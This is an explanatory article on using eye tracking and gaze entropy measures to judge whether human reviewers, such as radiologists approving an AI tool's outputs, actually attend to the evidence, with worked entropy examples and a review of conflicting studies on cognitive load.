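# Eye-tracking measures of whether reviewers attend to AI outputs and alerts

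## What can an eye tracker show about a reviewer's attention?

Eye tracking measures where a person looks. An eye tracker estimates either how the eyes move in the head or which point in the world the person is looking at. Researchers have used eye trackers for more than a century, in fields from linguistics to human factors, the study of how people work with machines (Nyström, Hooge and colleagues, 2025, *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 3*). Some now study reviewers, the people who must accept, correct or reject what an AI or other automated system produces. Organisations rely on reviewers to catch the system's errors, and eye tracking is one way to test whether reviewers look at what they would need to see to do so.

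*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, uses the example of a radiologist who checks head CT scans for bleeding in the brain. Suppose her screen shows the scan, the patient's notes, an AI tool's score for the probability of a haemorrhage, and a small panel outlining the regions the tool flagged as suspicious. The panel is an explanation, meaning material that accompanies an AI output to show why the system produced it. She presses "approve" for each patient, and by noon the hospital's log holds sixty timestamped approvals. Nobody can tell from the log whether she compared the outlined regions with the scan or only read the score before clicking.

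The difference matters because Gaube and colleagues define oversight as effective to the extent that it makes harm from the system less likely and less severe. They list three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and relying on it well enough that person and system together outperform either alone. Sixty approvals are not evidence that a reviewer has done any of these. The framework also sets three preconditions for monitoring: the relevant information must be available to the overseer, she must notice it, and she must interpret it correctly. Anyone can check whether the information is available by inspecting the screen. A gaze record is mainly evidence about whether she noticed it.

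### From camera image to scanpath

Most modern eye trackers film the eye with a camera while small lamps shine infrared light at it. In each image, the software locates the pupil and the bright spot where the cornea reflects the lamp, as described in *RELAY*, a paper on testing one such tracker with an artificial eye. If the lamp is to one side of the camera, the pupil looks dark because the eye absorbs most of the light that enters it. If the lamp shines along the camera's axis, the retina reflects some of the light back and the pupil looks bright. Either way, the pupil's centre shifts relative to the reflection when the eye turns. The software converts the positions of the pupil's centre and the reflection's centre into a gaze point on the screen. *The amplitude of small eye movements can be accurately estimated* describes this as the typical method for video trackers.

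That conversion has to fit the individual, so a session starts with a calibration in which the participant looks at targets in known positions. A second set of targets then shows the size of the remaining error. Even high-accuracy trackers of this type are typically off by about half a degree of visual angle, according to Hooge, Nyström and colleagues (2026) in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 6*. At a viewing distance of 70 centimetres, that is about 6 millimetres on the screen, or roughly a line of text.

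An eye tracker produces a stream of coordinates, which software must classify before anyone can interpret them. *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems*, a preliminary study, follows the usual steps. The tracker took 60 samples a second, and the software recorded a fixation, a period in which the eye rests on one place, when the gaze moved more slowly than 30 degrees a second for at least 60 milliseconds (about four samples). The fast jumps between fixations are called saccades. People need them because only the fovea, a small region at the centre of the retina, sees in fine detail. The brain suppresses new visual information during a saccade (Hessels, Nuthmann and colleagues, 2024, *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 1*), so people take in detail during fixations.

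Researchers choose the thresholds that define a fixation, and their choices vary. *Depressive symptoms and visual attention to others' eyes in healthy individuals* required gaze to stay within a radius of one degree for at least 100 milliseconds, while *Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour* used a minimum of 80 milliseconds. The same recording can therefore yield different numbers of fixations depending on the thresholds.

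To connect fixations with content, the researcher marks regions of the display, called areas of interest, and counts the looks in each. The radiologist's screen might have four: notes, scan, score and explanation panel. Dwell time is the total time the gaze spends in an area, but its definition also varies. The study of depressive symptoms summed the durations of fixations and saccades, while the study of risky choice summed only those of fixations. The scanpath is the ordered sequence of fixations, joined by saccades.

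The way researchers draw the areas can affect the result. A score in small type may be smaller than the tracker's error, in which case looks at the score are counted toward the area next to it. Hooge and colleagues cite a recommended minimum size of 1 to 1.5 degrees, or 12 to 18 millimetres viewed from 70 centimetres, and they advise researchers to repeat the analysis with slightly different areas to see whether the result holds. If the tool draws its outlines directly on the scan, a single fixation lands on both the evidence and the explanation, and no choice of areas can separate them.

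### Four claims about one look

"She looked at the scan" can mean at least four things: her gaze fell on it, her visual system processed what was there, she understood what it implied for the patient, or it changed her decision. An eye tracker directly supports only the first, within its margin of error, and the rest must be inferred.

Even when people look directly at something, they may not fully process it. Hessels and colleagues describe an experiment by Hooge and Erkelens in which people searched for a circle among letter Cs. On 5 to 55 per cent of trials, their eyes landed on the circle, moved to another item, and then came back. Apparently the eyes had moved on before the brain finished processing the circle. If this happens with a plain circle, it can presumably happen with a faint bleed.

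The psychologists Just and Carpenter proposed the eye–mind assumption, which holds that the eye stays on a word for as long as the mind is processing it. The assumption holds fairly well in reading, where people look longer at words that are long, rare or hard to predict. But a difficult word can also lengthen the fixation on the next word, so even in reading, the time spent on an item is not a clean measure of the mental work done on it. Hooge and colleagues make a weaker claim, that the brain is more likely to have processed an item if the person fixated it than if not. That seems about right, but an auditor would want much stronger evidence that a reviewer had processed an item.

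Eye tracking is even less able to show whether a reviewer understands an output. A radiologist who looks at the explanation panel for ten seconds may be checking each outline against the scan, or she may be unable to work out what the outlines mean. Dwell time is the same in both cases, so a researcher needs another method to tell them apart, such as asking questions about the case or including outputs with deliberate errors.

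To show that an item changed a decision, a researcher has to compare that decision with what the reviewer would have decided without the item, or with a different version of it. Cao, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Eyes are the Windows to AI Reliance*, had data for such a comparison. Thirty-five people worked out the top or bottom view of a block structure from a picture of its side, and an AI's suggestion appeared halfway through each trial. For some participants the AI was always right, and for others it was right on about half the squares. The researchers measured reliance by how closely the final answer matched the suggestion, what share of fixation time went to the suggestion, and how much participants said they had relied on it.

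The AI's quality affected how much people's agreement with it varied from trial to trial, but had no detectable effect on how much the share of their gaze on its suggestion varied. The average standard deviation of agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.05 with the perfect AI and 0.18 with the poor one. Earlier work on the same data had found a strong correlation between gaze on the suggestion and agreement with it. The groups had only 10 to 14 members, so the analysis could have missed a small effect on gaze. A long look at the advice also may not indicate reliance, since a person comparing the advice with the evidence has to look at the advice too.

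Asking people where they looked does not solve this problem. Hessels and colleagues cite work by Körner and others in which participants viewed scenes containing a weapon, and their estimates of how long they had looked at the people and objects were not very accurate.

### Attention without a look

Psychologists distinguish overt attention, in which people turn their eyes to what they are attending to, from covert attention, in which they don't. A driver who notices a cyclist at the edge of view while watching the road is attending to the cyclist covertly. An eye tracker records only overt attention, because covert attention involves no fixation on its object.

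How much a person can take in without looking directly at something depends on the display. Vision gets less sharp with distance from the point of fixation, but clutter often matters more. Hooge and colleagues explain this effect, called crowding, in which an object that is easy to identify on its own becomes hard to identify among neighbours, especially if the neighbours resemble it, are close to it, or lie further out in the periphery. A reviewer may therefore notice a large red warning on an empty background without fixating on it, but would probably have to fixate on a small bleed amid the grey textures of a CT scan to notice it.

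The absence of a look can therefore be more conclusive than a look. Hooge and colleagues argue that if a passer-by never looks near enough to the brand logo on an outdoor advertisement to make it out, we can say with confidence that he did not notice or process it. Similarly, if the radiologist's gaze never comes near a small, crowded region of the scan, she has not inspected that region on this viewing, regardless of what she approved. This inference requires a good recording, since trackers lose samples, and some knowledge of how far from the region a person could look and still see what is in it. That distance varies between people. For example, expert chess players take in a much larger part of a real chess position at one glance than novices do, and fixate fewer of the pieces.

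### Automation bias, complacency and verification

Gaze records interest automation researchers because several of the failures they study are at least partly failures of attention. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without seeking or weighing contrary evidence. Complacency is the neglect of monitoring by someone who has come to expect the system to work. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) found complacency where people had several tasks at once and the manual ones competed with the automated one for attention. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues) links automation bias to incorrect advice, which triggers it, and complacency to missing advice, which exposes it. A radiologist shows automation bias if she reports a nonexistent bleed that the tool flagged, and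 complacency if the tool misses a real bleed and she misses it too because she has stopped searching.

A reviewer over-relies on advice when she accepts it though it is wrong, and under-relies when she rejects it though it is right. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, call over-reliance "misuse" and trace failures of monitoring and biased decisions to it. Over-reliance and under-reliance describe the result of the reviewer's decision, whereas verification means checking the output against the underlying evidence before acting on it.

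A reviewer's decisions are a poor guide to whether they checked the tool's output. Suppose a tool for detecting bleeds on scans is right in 95 cases out of 100 and misses a bleed in the other five. A radiologist who approves every result without reading the scan is right 95 times. A colleague who studies every scan, and agrees with the tool whenever it is right, records the same decisions in those 95 cases. Their records differ only if the colleague catches at least one of the five missed bleeds. If all five are so faint that she misses them too, the records are identical even though only she checked the scans. A wrong approval is also ambiguous, because the reviewer may never have looked at the region, may have looked and failed to recognise the bleed, or may have recognised it and deferred to the tool.

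A hospital could get more of the informative cases by planting known errors, but each would still show only whether the reviewer caught the error. Cao and colleagues also point out that agreement and self-report are collected after the final decision, so they can improve only later cases. An eye tracker collects gaze data while the case is still open, and does so for the 95 correct outputs as well as the five wrong ones. The doctor who never opened the scan and the colleague who studied it would have very different gaze records.

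A reviewer who is verifying an output should then look back and forth between it and whatever they can check it against. *When Interfaces "Act for You"* (2026) measured something close to this with 72 users of a chat-based shopping assistant. In some tasks the assistant only recommended products, and in others it acted for the user, for instance by putting items in the cart. Half the users got minimal statements about what the assistant was doing, and half got a preview of each action with a reason. The researchers counted how often users' gaze switched between the assistant's messages and the decision controls, and timed how long it took to reach the updated cart after the assistant acted.

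With the previews and reasons, users looked at the chat more, and in the tasks where the assistant acted, they looked at the cart sooner. They did not switch back and forth more often, and how often they overrode the assistant did not reliably change. A study that had recorded only dwell time on the explanation would have reported a gain in attention and missed that switching had not increased.

### Where people look and how they scan

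Dwell time and fixation counts measure how much of the gaze each area received, but not the order in which people looked. Two radiologists could each spend 60 per cent of their viewing time on the scan, 20 per cent on the score and 20 per cent on the explanation panel. One might read the scan from end to end, then the score, then the panel, and approve. The other might keep returning from the panel to the scan to check whether each outline corresponds to anything. Their dwell times would be identical, but only the second is clearly comparing the tool's output with the scan.

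The scanpaths show the difference, but a scanpath can contain hundreds of fixations, and no two are alike. Researchers comparing many people therefore reduce each scanpath to a number, commonly entropy, a measure of unpredictability from information theory. Stationary gaze entropy measures how evenly looks are spread over the areas of interest. It also ignores order, so it could be the same for both radiologists. Gaze transition entropy measures how unpredictable the next area is, given the current one, so it can differ between them. Neither number shows which areas the person looked at, so researchers still need the dwell times to tell whether the person looked at the scan.

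## How are the two gaze entropy measures calculated?

Both measures apply the entropy formula from information theory to a record of where someone looked. Claude Shannon devised the formula in the 1940s to measure how unpredictable a source of messages is. An outcome with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p, so rarer outcomes are more surprising. Entropy is the average surprise, measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, because one yes-or-no question settles each toss. Four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because its tosses are easier to predict.

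In gaze research the outcomes are the areas of interest. Stationary gaze entropy is the entropy of where the looks fell:

SGE = −Σᵢ p(i) log₂ p(i)

Here i stands for an area, p(i) is the share of looks that fell in it, and Σᵢ means the sum over all areas. SGE is 0 if every look fell in the same area. With n areas, its maximum is log₂ n, which it reaches when each area received an equal share of the looks.

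Gaze transition entropy is the entropy of the next look when the current one is known:

GTE = −Σᵢ p(i) Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

The symbol p(j|i) is the probability that the next look falls in area j when the current look is in area i. The inner sum measures how unpredictable the next look is when the person is looking at area i. The outer sum averages this over all the areas, giving more weight to those the person looks at more. GTE is 0 if the current area always determines the next. In both formulas, an outcome that never occurs adds 0 to the sum.

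To estimate p(j|i), researchers build a transition matrix, a table with one row and one column for each area. Each cell holds the number of times the gaze moved from the row's area to the column's area. Dividing each count by its row's total gives the probabilities. Krejtz, Duchowski and colleagues describe these steps in *Gaze Transitions when Learning with Multimedia*. Suppose a radiologist's gaze left the explanation panel 20 times, moving to the scan 15 times and to the score 5 times. The panel's row then holds 0.75 for the scan and 0.25 for the score, and its entropy is 0.81 bits.

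### From cockpit instruments to paintings

Researchers counted gaze transitions long before they used entropy. In the 1940s, Paul Fitts and his colleagues worked out how likely pilots' eyes were to move from one instrument to another, and their results led to the standard "T" layout of the main cockpit instruments. Later researchers described a pilot's scan with a transition matrix. In *Entropy, Instrument Scan, and Pilot Workload*, Tole, Stephens and colleagues (1982) objected that such matrices are unwieldy or impossible to compare, and they wanted a single number that would not depend on the number or arrangement of instruments.

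Their fuller account, *Visual Scanning Behavior and Pilot Workload* (1983), credits a colleague, A. Natapoff, with the idea of using entropy. People ranging from non-pilots to NASA test pilots flew ten-minute runs on a desktop simulator while an eye tracker logged which of seven instruments they were looking at. An eighth category covered looks outside the tracker's range. Eight categories allow 56 ordered pairs of different categories, so the entropy of the pairs can be at most log₂ 56, or about 5.8 bits.

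Over a long recording, the entropy of pairs equals SGE plus GTE, so it falls if a pilot concentrates on fewer instruments or visits the same instruments in a more regular order. It also depends on how pairs are counted. A pilot who alternates between instruments 1 and 2 produces the overlapping pairs 1–2 and 2–1. Tole and colleagues at first counted both, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. They then decided that the two pairs were one pattern and revised the method so that no look counted twice, which reduces the entropy of the same scan to 0.

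They used the entropy formula only to describe how orderly the pilot's scan was. They also warned readers not to interpret "entropy" as a measure of how much information the pilot acquired from the displays.

Separating the two components required conditional entropy, the quantity in the GTE formula. According to *Measuring inter- and intra-individual differences in visual scan patterns* (Wiebel-Herboth, Krüger and Wollstadt, 2021), Krejtz, Szmidt and colleagues were the first to apply SGE and GTE systematically to scanpaths, in *Entropy-based statistical analysis of eye movement transitions* (2014) and a follow-up paper by the same group. Their participants viewed works of art.

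Shiferaw, Downey and Crewther (2019), in *A review of gaze entropy as a measure of visual scanning efficiency*, observed that researchers had been applying entropy to gaze without being clear about what aspect of scanning it measured. They proposed that SGE measures the overall dispersion of gaze and that GTE measures the efficiency of the scanning that produces it. The interpretation of SGE as dispersion follows directly from its formula, but the interpretation of GTE as efficiency is a hypothesis about what makes a scan more or less predictable and needs experimental evidence.

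### A worked example with three areas

In this hypothetical example, the radiologist's screen has three areas: the scan (evidence), the score (recommendation), and the panel (explanation). Each unbroken stay in an area counts as one look, however many fixations it contains, so there are no self-transitions, meaning moves from an area to itself.

If a reviewer cycles through the evidence, recommendation and explanation in that order, each area gets a third of her looks. Stationary gaze entropy (SGE) is then log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, the maximum for three areas. Gaze transition entropy (GTE) is 0 because the area she is looking at always determines where she looks next.

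If she instead moves from each area to either of the other two with equal probability, each area's share stays at a third and SGE stays at 1.585 bits. GTE is now 1 bit because each move has two equally likely destinations.

Now suppose she always returns to the evidence after looking at the recommendation or the explanation, and is equally likely to look at either one next. The evidence gets half the looks and the other two areas get a quarter each, so SGE is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. Her next look is uncertain only when she is looking at the evidence, which is half the time, so GTE is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 0 = 0.5 bits.

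The table adds two reviewers who each use only two of the areas.

| Order of looks | SGE (bits) | GTE (bits) | Looks at the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence, recommendation, explanation, repeated | 1.585 | 0 | one third |
| Random jumps to either other area | 1.585 | 1 | one third |
| Back to the evidence after every look elsewhere | 1.5 | 0.5 | half |
| Evidence and recommendation in alternation | 1 | 0 | half |
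| Recommendation and explanation in alternation | 1 | 0 | none |

A reviewer who alternates between the evidence and the recommendation has the same entropy scores as one who alternates between the recommendation and the explanation. The first may be checking the tool's score against the scan, while the second never looks at the scan and can only be comparing one of the tool's outputs with another.

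Reviewers who look at different areas can get the same scores, however many areas there are. The formulas depend only on probabilities, not on what the areas are, so swapping the names of two areas only changes the order in which the terms are added. For example, swapping "evidence" and "explanation" in the record of the reviewer who alternates between evidence and recommendation turns it into the record of the one who never saw the evidence. Likewise, a reviewer who keeps returning to the explanation scores 1.5 and 0.5, the same as the one who keeps returning to the evidence.

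The one exception is an SGE above log₂(n − 1), the maximum when the reviewer looks at only n − 1 of the n areas. A value that high means the reviewer looked at every area at least once. With three areas, any SGE above 1 bit means the reviewer looked at the evidence at some point. With ten areas, the threshold is 3.17 bits out of a possible 3.32, which few people would reach while doing a real task.

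### Looking back only one step

GTE depends only on the current look and the next one. It fully measures how predictable a scanpath is only if the scanpath is a first-order Markov process, meaning that once the current area is known, earlier looks don't help predict the next one.

Suppose the reviewer who keeps returning to the evidence strictly alternates between the other two areas: evidence, recommendation, evidence, explanation, and so on. Her next look is then fully predictable from her last two. But from the evidence she still goes to each of the other areas half the time, so her GTE is still 0.5 bits, the same as if she had chosen between them by tossing a coin. A systematic routine of comparing each output with the scan can therefore get the same score as a partly random one.

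People's scanpaths sometimes have this longer memory. Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues report that when Krejtz and colleagues tested the first-order assumption in their studies of art viewers, it held for most participants but not all. Many later studies used GTE without testing it. *Quantifying the predictability of visual scanpaths using active information storage* (Wollstadt, Hasenjäger and Wiebel-Herboth, 2020) proposed an alternative measure, active information storage, which is how much a person's past looks reduce the uncertainty about the next one. The estimation procedure uses the data to choose which past looks to include. If it includes only the latest look, active information storage equals SGE minus GTE.

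Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues compared active information storage with GTE in 11 people overtaking cars in a driving simulator. Some drivers' scanpaths depended on more than the latest fixation, and how far back the dependence went varied between drivers. Scanning became more predictable during overtaking, but only active information storage detected this in the drivers who did not fit the first-order assumption. The sample was small, and a driver's mirrors and lanes are not much like a reviewer's screen. However, when a reviewer works through a checklist, their next look is also likely to depend on more than the current one.

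### Dividing by the maximum

The maximum of each measure depends on the number of areas, n, so researchers often divide each score by its maximum to get a value from 0 to 1. The maximum for SGE is log₂ n. For GTE it is log₂(n − 1) without self-transitions and log₂ n with them. The reviewer who keeps returning to the evidence has a normalised SGE of 0.95 and a normalised GTE of 0.5. If a researcher leaves out self-transitions but divides by log₂ 3, even random jumps score only 0.63 instead of 1.

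Normalised scores still depend on which areas the researcher drew. Suppose the researcher adds the hospital's logo as a fourth area, and a radiologist never looks at it but divides her looks equally among the other three. Her SGE is still 1.585 bits, but the maximum is now 2, so her normalised score drops from 1 to 0.79 although her gaze has not changed. A catch-all category also raises the maximum. In the cockpit study, the category for looks outside the tracker's range raised it from 5.4 bits to 5.8.

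### Other choices that change the number

Researchers can define areas by meaning or lay a uniform grid over the display. Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues used eight areas relevant to driving, including the mirrors, the speedometer and the lanes ahead. With a grid, nobody has to judge what matters, and the method can also be used when people move around. In *Real-Time Mobile Transition Matrix Entropy Based on Eye and Head Movements*, Krejtz, Hughes and colleagues place an imaginary sphere around the wearer of a mobile tracker and divide it into equal plates.

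The two approaches can give very different values for the same gaze. If half of a reviewer's fixations are on the evidence and a quarter are on each of the other two areas, her SGE is 1.5 bits. If the researcher splits the scan into four squares and her fixations there fall equally among them, SGE rises to 2.5 bits. The finer division captures how widely she searched the scan, but it also mixes movements within the evidence with movements between the evidence and the tool's output. A researcher studying verification would want to keep these separate.

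Self-transitions have a large effect on GTE. Krejtz and colleagues included them, on the diagonal of the matrix, in their study of multimedia learning, while the pilot studies left them out. If self-transitions count and the reviewer with the fixed cycle makes an average of five fixations before leaving an area, her next fixation stays in the same area with a probability of 0.8 and moves on with a probability of 0.2. Her GTE is then 0.72 bits instead of 0. For a reviewer who jumps at random but also makes five fixations per visit, GTE is 0.92 bits instead of 1. The difference between the two reviewers, which was the largest possible, shrinks to 0.2 bits because most of each score now reflects how long they stay in an area. The threshold for a fixation also matters, since software that splits one long fixation into two adds a self-transition.

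Leaving out self-transitions also has a drawback. If SGE is calculated from the same list of unbroken visits, no area can have more than about half the visits, because each visit must be followed by one to a different area. SGE then cannot fall much below 1 bit for anyone who moves between areas repeatedly. A reviewer who stares at the score and occasionally glances at the scan would get an SGE of about 1 bit, as if she had divided her attention equally between them.

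Calculating SGE from the time spent in each area, instead of the number of fixations, would reveal the staring. If a reviewer makes the same number of fixations in each of three areas, but those on the evidence last 600 milliseconds and the others 200, the count-based SGE is 1.585 bits and the duration-based one is 1.37. Lee and Jung (2026), in *Structural Coupling Between Shannon Entropy and Dwell-Time Entropy*, calculated both for 10 design students viewing pictures of cars and 20 students identifying simulated emergencies at a nuclear power plant. The two versions correlated at 0.84 in the car task and 0.89 in the power plant task. When they averaged each participant's scores first, to account for repeated measurements, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.91.

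Lee and Jung point out that some of this agreement is built in, because an area that gets more fixations usually accumulates more time. They do not claim that the two measures are interchangeable. A high correlation means that people who score high on one tend to score high on the other, but the values can differ, so a threshold set with fixation counts would not necessarily work with durations.

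An entropy rate can also account for durations. Tole and colleagues divided the entropy of each pair of instruments by the average time spent on it and added up the results, which gives a rate in bits per second. Pilots averaged about 1 bit per second, and the researchers put the maximum at about 6. Someone who looks at the same things in the same order at half the speed has the same SGE and GTE but half the entropy rate.

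The length of the recording matters too. If a reviewer spends one minute on the evidence and the next on the recommendation, SGE from fixation counts is 0 for each minute but close to 1 bit for both minutes together. Tole and colleagues kept the flying task constant for ten minutes so they could treat the scan as steady. A reviewer's task is less steady, because reading a case and deciding on it probably call for different patterns of looking. *Information Difference of Transfer Entropies between Head Motion and Eye Movement* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes one adaptation for changing displays, which applies the idea of GTE to separate bins of time.

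Calculating GTE continuously while a person works raises the same problem, and it is not yet clear that it can be done well. *Evaluating the efficacy of real time gaze transition entropy* reports a failed attempt to validate such a calculation with viewers of the Mona Lisa, and a failed attempt to reproduce earlier results from Krejtz's group. The researchers planned to revise their software, so their implementation may have been at fault.

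Heat-map entropy is calculated from a map of how much gaze each point of the display received, usually after software has spread every fixation over the neighbouring pixels. Like SGE, it describes how widely the gaze was spread, but it also depends on the size of the pixels and the amount of blurring. It contains no information about the order of fixations. Other measures called entropy describe the tiny movements of the eye during a single fixation. Melnyk, Friedman and Komogortsev (2024), in *What can entropy metrics tell us about the characteristics of ocular fixation trajectories?*, tested six of these and found that they identified features such as slow drift, probable eye tremor and misclassified fixations. These measures do not show which parts of a screen someone looked at.

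### Too few looks to fill the matrix

A short recording gives a misleading GTE. Ten areas allow 90 different transitions from one area to another, but a recording of 200 fixations contains at most 199 transitions, or about two for each cell of the matrix. Many cells will be empty by chance, and the formula gives those transitions a probability of zero.

The resulting estimate tends to be too low. For example, if a fair coin is tossed twice, half the time it lands the same way twice, and the estimated entropy is 0. The other half of the time it lands once each way, and the estimate is 1 bit. The average estimate is therefore 0.5 bits, though the coin's true entropy is 1 bit. *An entropy estimator of population variability in nominal data* (2008) found the same downward bias in simulated samples from 30 artificial distributions.

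The error can be large for GTE. If a reviewer viewing ten areas always moves at random to one of the other nine, her true GTE is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. With 20 departures from each area, or about 200 looks, the formula gives 2.84 bits on average. With five departures from each area, it gives 1.91 bits. The error is much smaller for SGE, which requires estimates of only ten probabilities. With 200 independent looks spread evenly over the ten areas, SGE would be too low by about 0.03 bits.

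So a reviewer who approves cases quickly will tend to have a lower GTE than a slower colleague, even if both scan in the same way. The difference is not evidence of more orderly or efficient scanning.

This could affect published comparisons. In the multimedia study by Krejtz and colleagues, 43 students learned the Towers of Hanoi puzzle from a text with a static picture, an animation or an interactive simulation. The researchers used ten areas and counted self-transitions, so each student's matrix had 100 cells. Judging by the average time on the page and the average length of a fixation, students made roughly 130 fixations at most. The simulation group had a lower transition entropy than the static-picture group, 0.38 against 0.49, which the researchers took as a sign of more organised looking. But the simulation group also made significantly fewer fixations, and bias from sparse data would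 push the scores in the same direction. (The entropy in that study was a simplified version, so the values are not comparable with GTE from elsewhere.)

Researchers can reduce the problem in several ways. Tole and colleagues adjusted their estimates for the number of pairs in each run. In the 2008 simulations, the bias was nearly eliminated by bootstrapping, which draws repeated samples from the data to estimate how far the entropy falls short. Bootstrapping would need adapting for GTE because successive looks are not independent. Researchers can also shuffle a person's looks many times and calculate GTE for each shuffled version, which shows what value to expect from that many looks in random order. Zhang and colleagues did this for a related measure that links head and eye movements. Comparing people over equal numbers of looks also helps, though it means discarding data from the slower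 ones.

The simplest remedy is to use fewer areas. With three areas and no self-transitions, there are six possible transitions, so 200 looks provide about 33 for each. But if the whole scan is one area, the matrix no longer shows whether the radiologist looked from an outline in the explanation panel to the matching part of the scan or to a different part.

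## Does gaze entropy rise or fall with cognitive load?

Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on a person's limited attention and working memory. Gaze entropy has risen with load in some experiments and fallen in others. The direction seems to depend on where the extra demand requires people to look. If entropy reliably changed in one direction, a hospital could use an eye tracker to detect when a radiologist was overloaded and might be approving the AI tool's outputs without checking them.

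### Conflicting results

Researchers cannot observe cognitive load directly, so they usually make a task harder and measure what changes. Ayala, Zafar and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of task difficulty on gaze behaviour during landing*, did this with 18 inexperienced pilots, who had at most 280 flight hours each. Each pilot landed a simulated Cessna ten times in light wind and ten times in strong wind, while an eye tracker recorded looks at ten areas of interest. In strong wind, stationary gaze entropy (SGE) fell from 1.7 to 1.5 bits and gaze transition entropy (GTE) from 1.3 to 1.1 bits. The pilots spent more of their time looking at the runway and less on the horizon and the airspeed and power indicators. They also landed less accurately, touching down an average of 73 feet from the centreline, compared with 23 in light wind.

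Ayala and colleagues attribute this to task difficulty, which they distinguish from cognitive load. Strong wind requires more corrections at the controls, but it doesn't necessarily give the pilot more to hold in working memory.

Diaz-Piedra, Rieiro and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of flight complexity on gaze entropy*, had better evidence that load rose. Fifteen attack-helicopter pilots from the Spanish army flew exercises at three levels of complexity, with emergencies in the upper two. During the emergencies, theta activity, a slow electrical rhythm in the brain, increased by about 12 per cent at the front of the head. The pilots also made more errors and rated the task load higher as complexity increased. Their gaze entropy fell by about 2 per cent.

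The researchers conclude that entropy is a sensitive index of task load. But a fall of 2 per cent, even if consistent across a group, would be hard to detect in one person's record. Pilots in the landing study differed from one another by far more than that. In light wind, the standard deviation of their SGE was 0.4 bits, about a quarter of the mean.

In surgery, gaze entropy has risen with cognitive load. *Quantifying the cognitive cost of laparo-endoscopic single-site surgeries* compared standard keyhole surgery, which uses several small incisions, with a technique in which all the instruments go through a single incision. The participants were trainees and attending surgeons, none of whom had used the single-incision technique. That technique raised gaze entropy in both groups, and accuracy and complexity ratings also indicated a higher load. Entropy also rose as simulated exercises became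 more complex for 18 surgical residents, and as reported workload increased for eight trainees in robotic surgery.

Anxiety may raise entropy too. Lee and Jung (2025), in *The Effect of Visual Attention Dispersion on Cognitive Response Time*, summarise a study by Gotardi and colleagues in which drivers had higher gaze entropy and looked more at both the road and the instrument panel when they were more anxious. Lee and Jung also cite an experiment by Jordan and Slater on stress in virtual reality. However, they report in their text that stress had no significant effect on entropy and in their table that it increased entropy, so their summary can't be used as evidence either way.

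*Effects of Threat Visibility and Geographic Knowledge on Attention Allocation* (Maeng and Itoh, 2025) found no significant difference in either kind of entropy. Forty people supervised a simulated drone over the Akihabara district of Tokyo and dealt with four emergencies: an approaching bird, a flock of birds, a sudden strong wind and a burning building. Some had a satellite map and others a road map, and some received information about the area beforehand.

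This is only weak evidence that load has no effect on entropy, because the emergencies differed in kind and the experiment did not vary load itself. The experiment also used only two areas of interest, the drone's camera view and the ground control display, so searching the whole map and staring at one corner of it would both have counted as looking at the same area. Maeng and Itoh acknowledge that this may have made entropy less sensitive.

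The paper did report that the probability of moving between the two areas differed between emergencies, but this result is hard to interpret. With two areas, the probabilities of staying in one and leaving it must add up to 1, so a statistical test should give the same result for both. But for the camera view, the test statistic was 0.29 for staying and 4.68 for leaving. The published values therefore can't be the transition probabilities that the paper's formula defines.

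### Strong wind again, with the opposite result

Results conflict among studies of pilots as well as between pilots and surgeons. Ayala, Kearns and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the role of flight phase and task difficulty*, repeated the comparison between calm and windy landings with 24 licensed pilots in a more realistic simulator. This time entropy rose in strong wind, but only on the final approach, where SGE increased from 1.74 to 1.93 bits and GTE from 1.33 to 1.54. Over the whole flight, wind had no effect on either measure.

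The pilots rated the windy landings as more demanding but flew them better, with a typical airspeed error on the final approach of 9.8 knots in wind and 18.2 in calm air. Ayala and colleagues suggest that licensed pilots may respond to a crosswind by gathering information more widely, which helps them keep control. They also suggest that the task may not have been hard enough to make entropy fall. The headwind on the final approach complicates the comparison, because a headwind makes an aircraft easier to control.

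The length of the recordings may also have contributed. Because the headwind slowed the aircraft, the windy flights lasted 244 seconds on average instead of 176. Short recordings make GTE too low, so a longer final approach would have a higher measured GTE even if the pilot scanned the same way. This bias can't explain the fall in the earlier study, where the windy landings were also longer.

The two experiments differed in the pilots' experience, the phase of flight, the direction of the wind and the length of the recording. The effect of wind on entropy could depend on any of these, and the experiments can't show which one mattered.

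### Two demands in one experiment

An experiment that adds two kinds of demand to the same task avoids some of these problems. *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation* (Cui, Sato and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed recordings from one such experiment by Sato and colleagues. Forty students performed three tasks at once on the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a computer simulation of a flight crew's work. The analysis excluded one student whose error rate on the monitoring task exceeded 50 per cent.

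In the tracking task, students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle inside a square. In the monitoring task, they watched four gauges and pressed a key when a pointer reached the top or bottom, which meant a malfunction. An automated aid showed a red light when it detected a malfunction and a green light otherwise. In each session it gave 28 correct warnings and 12 false alarms, a reliability of 70 per cent. In the communication task, students heard radio messages and used a mouse to change the frequency of the relevant radio.

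Every student did one 20-minute session with easy tracking and one with difficult tracking, in which the force moving the circle changed twice as often. One group heard 4 messages per session and the other heard 16. Each of the three tasks counted as one area of interest.

Difficult tracking lowered GTE from 0.23 to 0.19, whereas frequent messages raised it from 0.19 to 0.22. The data were about a million times more likely if tracking difficulty affected GTE than if it didn't, but only about nine times more likely if message frequency did. Cui and colleagues had predicted that both demands would lower GTE.

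SGE moved in the same directions as GTE. The paper gives mean SGE as 0.72 for easy tracking and 0.58 for difficult tracking, and gives the same two means for frequent and infrequent messages, respectively. The other statistics are consistent with this repetition, although it looks like a copying error. The test statistics and effect sizes together imply that the two differences were within a few per cent of each other. Both comparisons divide the same sessions, so their overall averages should be almost equal. Two equal differences around the same average would produce the same pair of means.

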